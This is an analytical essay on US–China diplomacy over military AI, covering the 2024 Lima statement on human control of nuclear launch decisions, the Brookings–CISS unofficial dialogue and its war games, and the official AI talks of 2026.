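Biden and Xi reached a more definite result when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House wording quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. They also called for prudence in developing military AI. China had never made such a statement before, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI*. Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation to the unofficial Brookings–CISS dialogue, linked the statement to those talks.

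Nover's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* called the Lima agreement a big victory for Biden. Brookings suggests instead that each government already wanted this restraint for its own reasons, and that they negotiated only when and where to announce it. If so, the agreement changed little about either military's plans. It still had some value, because a government that keeps people in control of nuclear weapons can't reassure its rival until it says so publicly.

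China's position had not been obvious. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling* (2024) reported that two months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, China had declined to sign a document on military AI that included a call for human control over nuclear use. The document covered much more than nuclear weapons, so the refusal does not show that Beijing opposed the principle. Xi may have found it easier to endorse one sentence with Biden than to accept a long text negotiated at another country's summit.

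Wang and Zhu were partly wrong, since the clearest early agreement concerned nuclear weapons, which they had thought an especially difficult subject. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), written a week after Geneva, was closer to the outcome, suggesting human control over nuclear weapons as a topic for future talks. But Wang and Zhu were writing mainly about arms control, and the Lima agreement set no verifiable limits.

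### What human control leaves to machines

The Lima wording allows a president to make the final decision while depending on AI for nearly everything he knows about an attack. Software could interpret the radar signals, estimate where the missiles will land, and recommend a response. The wording also permits launch on warning if a person gives the order, and it leaves unclear whether a leader who has authorised local commanders in advance has kept enough control.

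In a hypothetical example, an AI warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of nights without one. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack on any given night is one in 1,000. Over 100,000 such nights there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise 999 false alarms on the other 99,900 nights. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9 per cent, would be real. A leader who retaliated because of one alarm would probably start a nuclear war by mistake.

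A second system with the same error rates would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first system's. Both alarms would sound on about 98 nights with a real attack and 10 without one, so about 91 per cent of double alarms would be real. But if the same AI model interpreted both sets of sensors, it might make the same mistake twice, and the second alarm would add much less. A rule for warning systems might therefore require evidence that does not pass through the same software.

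AI could also weaken strategic stability even if people made every launch decision. If it helped the United States find China's mobile missiles and submarines, Chinese leaders might lose confidence in their second-strike capability. The Lima agreement addresses this danger, and the clashes that autonomous weapons might start, only through its general call for prudence. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (May 2026) still urged the two countries' leaders to tell each other how they saw the nuclear dangers of AI.

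### Lu's position on the talks

A limited search found no comment by Lu on what Woodside, Geneva or Lima achieved, and his essay does not mention the official talks. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024), a China Daily report on Geneva, quoted Zhu. The Global Times quoted Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who is a different person from Lu. At the Brookings webinar, Kahl brought up the Lima statement in his opening remarks, but Lu did not respond to it. Lu argued more generally for restraint in developing and using military AI.

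The clearest view on AI in NC3 published under Lu's name is still the warning in the 2021 joint study. Zhang and Lu's article lists command and control, nuclear weapons and air-defence warning among the areas where Russia has developed AI, but it does not discuss the risks in those areas. Lu was also a guest on the CISS podcast episode *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), which included a segment on the risks of putting AI into early-warning and command systems. The published notes do not identify who spoke in that segment.

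## 2025–2026: war games, unofficial dialogue and renewed official talks

Lu said little in public about the official talks of 2024, but he was already discussing military AI with American specialists in private. He belongs to the Chinese team in the Track II dialogue between Brookings and CISS. CISS's interim report on the dialogue (2024) names 17 members of that team, including two retired PLA senior colonels, and says a few others preferred to stay anonymous. The dialogue began in October 2019. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 rounds by June 2026.

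The idea for the dialogue came out of a conference that Tsinghua hosted in July 2019. Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue while at Brookings, said at the Brookings webinar in January 2025 that by then AI had beaten the best human Go players, people in both capitals were talking about an arms race, and the two countries had few ways to discuss the subject. He believed that norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had started between the superpowers and then reached other countries, and he hoped AI norms might do the same.

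### Private talks and a shared glossary

For the first few years the participants published nothing about the dialogue, which Meserole thought reduced the pressure. They also made time for dinners and side conversations. The personal relationships helped when the pandemic forced the meetings online.

Before the early rounds, each team sent the other memos explaining how it understood particular topics. Meserole thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. If American planners believe that Chinese planners don't understand these failures, they will expect China to rush out badly tested weapons, and may skip their own tests to keep up. Chinese planners can reason the same way about Americans. A memo showing that the other side understands the failures weakens the reason to rush, although a government can understand a danger and still accept it in order to be first.

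The glossary took longer. By February 2023, according to CISS, the Chinese team had proposed 64 terms and the American team 42, and the two had agreed on joint interpretations of 25. A year later, in Munich, they discussed the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They published a glossary in August 2024. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the terminology group in 2023, said at the webinar that when members discussed "meaningful human control", they also wanted to learn why the two countries understood it differently.

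In a 2018 paper for UN talks on conventional weapons, China described lethal autonomous weapons as, among other things, impossible to stop once started. That definition excludes any weapon with an off switch, even if it chooses its own targets. An American official who heard China support a ban on autonomous weapons might think it had promised far more than it had.

### Games that hid who was at fault

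Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed many of the dialogue's war games. She began with short hypothetical cases, meant to get participants away from their prepared remarks. The first set included AI and nuclear use, though she had wondered whether the group was ready for that subject. Other cases covered disinformation and the accidental use of AI-enabled conventional weapons. The two teams took turns writing the cases, and Schneider thought their choice of subjects showed what each country feared most.

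When the group met in person, Chinese and American participants played on the same team. Schneider wrote the accidents so that nobody could tell which country's system had gone wrong, so participants did not have to defend their own country's military and could concentrate on stopping the crisis from growing.

Lu told the Brookings webinar that the discussions had impressed him most, because people with very different backgrounds worked through the same situation. The published transcript was generated automatically and has many errors, but his main points are clear. He said AI can give commanders better information much faster, but also creates uncertainty that can escalate a conflict. According to Lu, nobody in the games wanted to lose control, and almost everyone stressed keeping a human in the loop. He concluded that states should show restraint in developing and using military AI, and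 that the world urgently needs rules for it.

This is sensible advice, but the games are fairly weak evidence for it because they removed much of what makes a real accident dangerous. In the earlier example of the sunken patrol boat, State B's leaders knew whose weapon had sunk it and had no colleagues from State A at the table to explain. Mixed teams can show that specialists share an interest in avoiding an accidental war, but not how two rival commands would behave. Neither Schneider nor Lu reported how often a team had escalated. Schneider acknowledged that her account was fairly optimistic and said the games had also exposed disagreements and misperceptions.

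Keeping a person involved may also be harder than the players assumed. Qi Haotian of Peking University, another member of the Chinese team, argues in the collection by Xiao and colleagues that the problem goes well beyond who has final control. AI enters at many points in a large system of people and machines, and the commander at the end may be approving a choice that software has already narrowed down.

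### Did the dialogue lead to the Lima statement?

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon under secretary, told the Brookings webinar that keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions was one of the dialogue's areas of agreement. He said his group was proud that Biden and Xi had endorsed the principle in Lima. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation funds the dialogue, went further, attributing the progress to the glossary.

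The timing fits, since the glossary came out three months before Lima. The participants could also reach officials, because Kahl had served in Biden's administration and CISS does research for China's Foreign Ministry. But Washington had already included the principle in the first version of its Political Declaration in February 2023, so it did not need the dialogue to think of it. If the talks made a difference, it was more likely in Beijing, where scholars could report that the Americans were serious and that a short bilateral promise was possible.

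Qi writes that unofficial dialogues have had "tangible policy impact", but gives no example. The dialogue may well have helped, but nobody has shown that it did. Neither Qi nor Kahl identifies an official who relied on the talks, and Kahl and Forrest want the project to look successful.

### Is AI safety easier to agree on than cyber norms?

The webinar's moderator, Ryan Hass of Brookings, asked Lu what cyber governance could learn from the AI talks. Lu answered that governments had spent a lot of time on norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace, but they lacked the technology to verify compliance and ended up accusing each other of violations. He thought it a very good start that people working on AI governance were now more concerned with safety. He said that safety was a more technical subject and that no country wants AI to get out of control. He suggested that cyber diplomats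 also pay more attention to the technical side.

Lu has a good case for civilian AI. Companies can let outsiders test a chatbot, and researchers in Beijing and California can compare testing methods without revealing military secrets. Safety also has an advantage Lu did not mention, which is that a state benefits from making its own systems reliable even if its rival does nothing, whereas a state that stops hacking while its rival continues gives something up.

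The case is much weaker for secret military systems. Test results for missile-warning software would show an enemy what the software misses. Americans could not verify a Chinese promise that an officer checks every alarm any better than they could verify a promise not to hack NC3 systems. The common interest is also narrower than Lu suggested. Each country wants its own AI under control, but in a war it would welcome the failure of the other's and might try to cause it.

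A military system can also be entirely reliable and still make war more likely. Software that found China's mobile missile launchers without error would pass engineering safety tests, but it would threaten China's second-strike capability more than a faulty version would.

Xiao Qian of CISS gives another reason for doubt in her essay in Xiao and colleagues (2026). She warns that as AI becomes more autonomous and opaque, governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. Cyber diplomacy has struggled with largely the same attribution problem for years. Lu is probably right that safety is the best place to begin, but most of what the two countries can easily agree on concerns civilian AI. The memos on failure show that general knowledge of what goes wrong, rather than the details of any one weapon, can carry over to armies.

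### Has China held back?

Lu's claim that China was restraining itself in military AI came shortly after Schneider complained that China lacked policies to match the published American ones. China had, however, issued a position paper on military AI in December 2021, urging all countries, especially major powers, to be prudent and responsible.

Appealing to all countries is still different from instructing one's own army. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Qi calls China's approach "somewhat more explicitly regulatory" than the American one, but his own description suggests the opposite, since the Chinese documents he cites are diplomatic initiatives and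 he names no procedure that binds the PLA.

More recent Chinese statements have the same limitation. In March 2026, defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin warned against giving algorithms the power of life and death, according to Tencent News' *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI*. He was answering a question about American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran.

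Outsiders can compare a military's conduct with a published rule, but they have no such test for Lu's claim. The Pentagon could still apply its directive loosely, and the PLA could have strict rules that it keeps secret.

The visible parts of China's programme suggest an effort to keep up. According to Qi, Xi has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentisation" of the armed forces. Qi also thinks that neither country will make concessions over military AI on its own initiative. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) warn in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of the United States' AI-enabled armaments on China–US strategic stability") that America's programme could encourage pre-emptive nuclear strikes and set off an arms race. They recommend that China greatly improve its ability to fight with AI while promoting global rules.

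Ding and Jiang believe that China must build more to stay safe, which is how arms-race stability breaks down. Their advice agrees with Xi's instructions, though as academics they don't set PLA policy. Meserole was right to say at the webinar that the answer depends on what one means by an arms race, but there is more public evidence that China is competing than that it is holding back.

### Lu's changing view of AGI

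At the same webinar, Lu said he did not believe the current technical path would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He said the systems he used were very good at generating text and images, and he expected more data and larger models to improve them, but not enough to reach AGI. He added that people tend to overestimate what a technology will do soon and underestimate what it will do in the long run.

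In this case he underestimated how fast AI would progress in the short run. Ten days after the webinar, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained by trial and error to work through problems step by step. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

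Lu's picture of AI as a generator of text and images is therefore out of date. His prediction about AGI could still be right, because solving contest problems is much narrower than matching people across most intellectual tasks. He could also say that training by trial and error is a different path from the one he had in mind. But the progress since January 2025 supports the views of the colleagues in China who disagreed with him much more than it supports his confidence.

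Lu has since become more cautious. At the 2026 Shanghai Forum, he still called AGI timelines too optimistic and warned of lasting problems if huge spending on chips brought no major breakthrough. In his June essay for Xiao and colleagues, he describes a dispute between people who think AGI needs a new understanding of intelligence and people who expect to reach it with bigger models. He leaves the outcome open and does not repeat the flat prediction.

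The essay is mainly about how governments should act under that uncertainty. Lu says the United States follows a "model-centric" path, in which a few large companies concentrate money and computing power on the most capable models. This may produce breakthroughs quickly, but changing direction will be hard if the method stalls. He says China follows a "general-purpose infrastructure path", spreading AI through factories and public services while the state coordinates computing networks and data. He thinks this is more stable, though coordination is costly and breakthroughs are hard to predict. He considers neither path better, and said at the Shanghai Forum that they might converge.

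Some of his historical claims are doubtful. He dates America's systematic preparation for AGI to a 2016 White House report, but that report endorsed experts' view that general AI was at least decades away. He also writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, but in his earlier essay on AI as a strategic technology he cited the April 2023 Politburo meeting that called for attention to developing it. A meeting summary may not count as a strategic document, but Chinese leaders were clearly interested in AGI.

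The June essay does not discuss weapons. Schneider made the link to war at the webinar, arguing that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than whether a machine meets the definition. Leaders who think a system reasons as well as their best advisers may let it make strategic decisions. Widespread scepticism like Lu's would make that less likely and give governments less reason to rush. But if AI kept improving anyway, sceptical governments would have less time to prepare rules for it.

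### The official talks of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing meeting in May 2026 to launch a government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its purpose was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Part of Lu's agenda was close to this. In *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, Lu and Cai (2025) had seen room for cooperation on AI safety, technical standards and preventing the spread of intelligent weapons. Keeping such weapons from terrorists would benefit both governments and require neither to give up its own. Openly released AI models are a harder problem, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and Chinese companies are prominent among those releasing them.

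Lu was less conciliatory in the Chinese press than in the Track II talks, where he stressed shared dangers. In June he told People's Daily Online (2026) that American lobbying groups were running organised smear campaigns against China's AI industry to promote decoupling and protect the market share of American companies. He may be right about the groups' motives.

The two governments also interpret their new phrase, a relationship of "strategic stability", differently. According to NCUSCR (2026), an American organisation that promotes ties with China, Washington sees it as little different from its other recent approaches, while Beijing takes it as recognition of China's superpower status.

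In July, Xiao Qian interviewed Lu and Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) for the CISS podcast on strategic stability. She asked how AI changes old assumptions about deterrence and what the official dialogue should prioritize. The show notes list the topics and times but none of the answers, so they are not evidence of Lu's position.

Lu's colleague Sun Chenghao has been more specific about nuclear command. In his essay for Xiao and colleagues, he calls a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic and says both countries should consider the possible benefits of using it there. He wants them to break nuclear systems down into separate steps, assess the danger at each one and agree on red lines. He also suggests persuading Britain, France and Russia to endorse human control over nuclear weapons. No statement by Lu endorsing these views has come to light. Sun's approach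 is more practical than a ban, since these systems already use software throughout and inspectors could not search them. But he does not address the difficult question of where any red line should be.

In September 2026, after another summit, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (Axios: *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Qi had suggested in June that officials use such a channel to find out whether a dangerous malfunction was real, whether someone had faked it and whether it was spreading, and leave blame until later. They would exchange a short form giving the time of the incident, the sector affected, how sure they were about who caused it and what they had done to contain it.

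Speed would matter a great deal. Dong Ting writes in the same collection that one message from Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis took nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy in readable form. In the earlier example of a false missile warning, State B would have only minutes to decide what to do. A quick message from State A might persuade B's leaders to wait, but A would have to admit that its weapon had failed, and B would have to believe A.

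Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. A search found no comment by Lu on the September announcement or the Shenzhen meeting.

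Bessent's version would go much further than the Lima statement, whose commitment to human control covered only nuclear weapons. It is also much vaguer. Warships of both countries carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a person would be too slow. Both navies would need to change how they defend their ships if someone had to approve each shot, but not if it were enough for an officer to have switched the gun on. With no text, each government can choose the reading it prefers. Yang reported in *Machine warfare is coming* that UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, does not expect a global convention on military AI in the short term, so other countries are unlikely to settle the matter soon.
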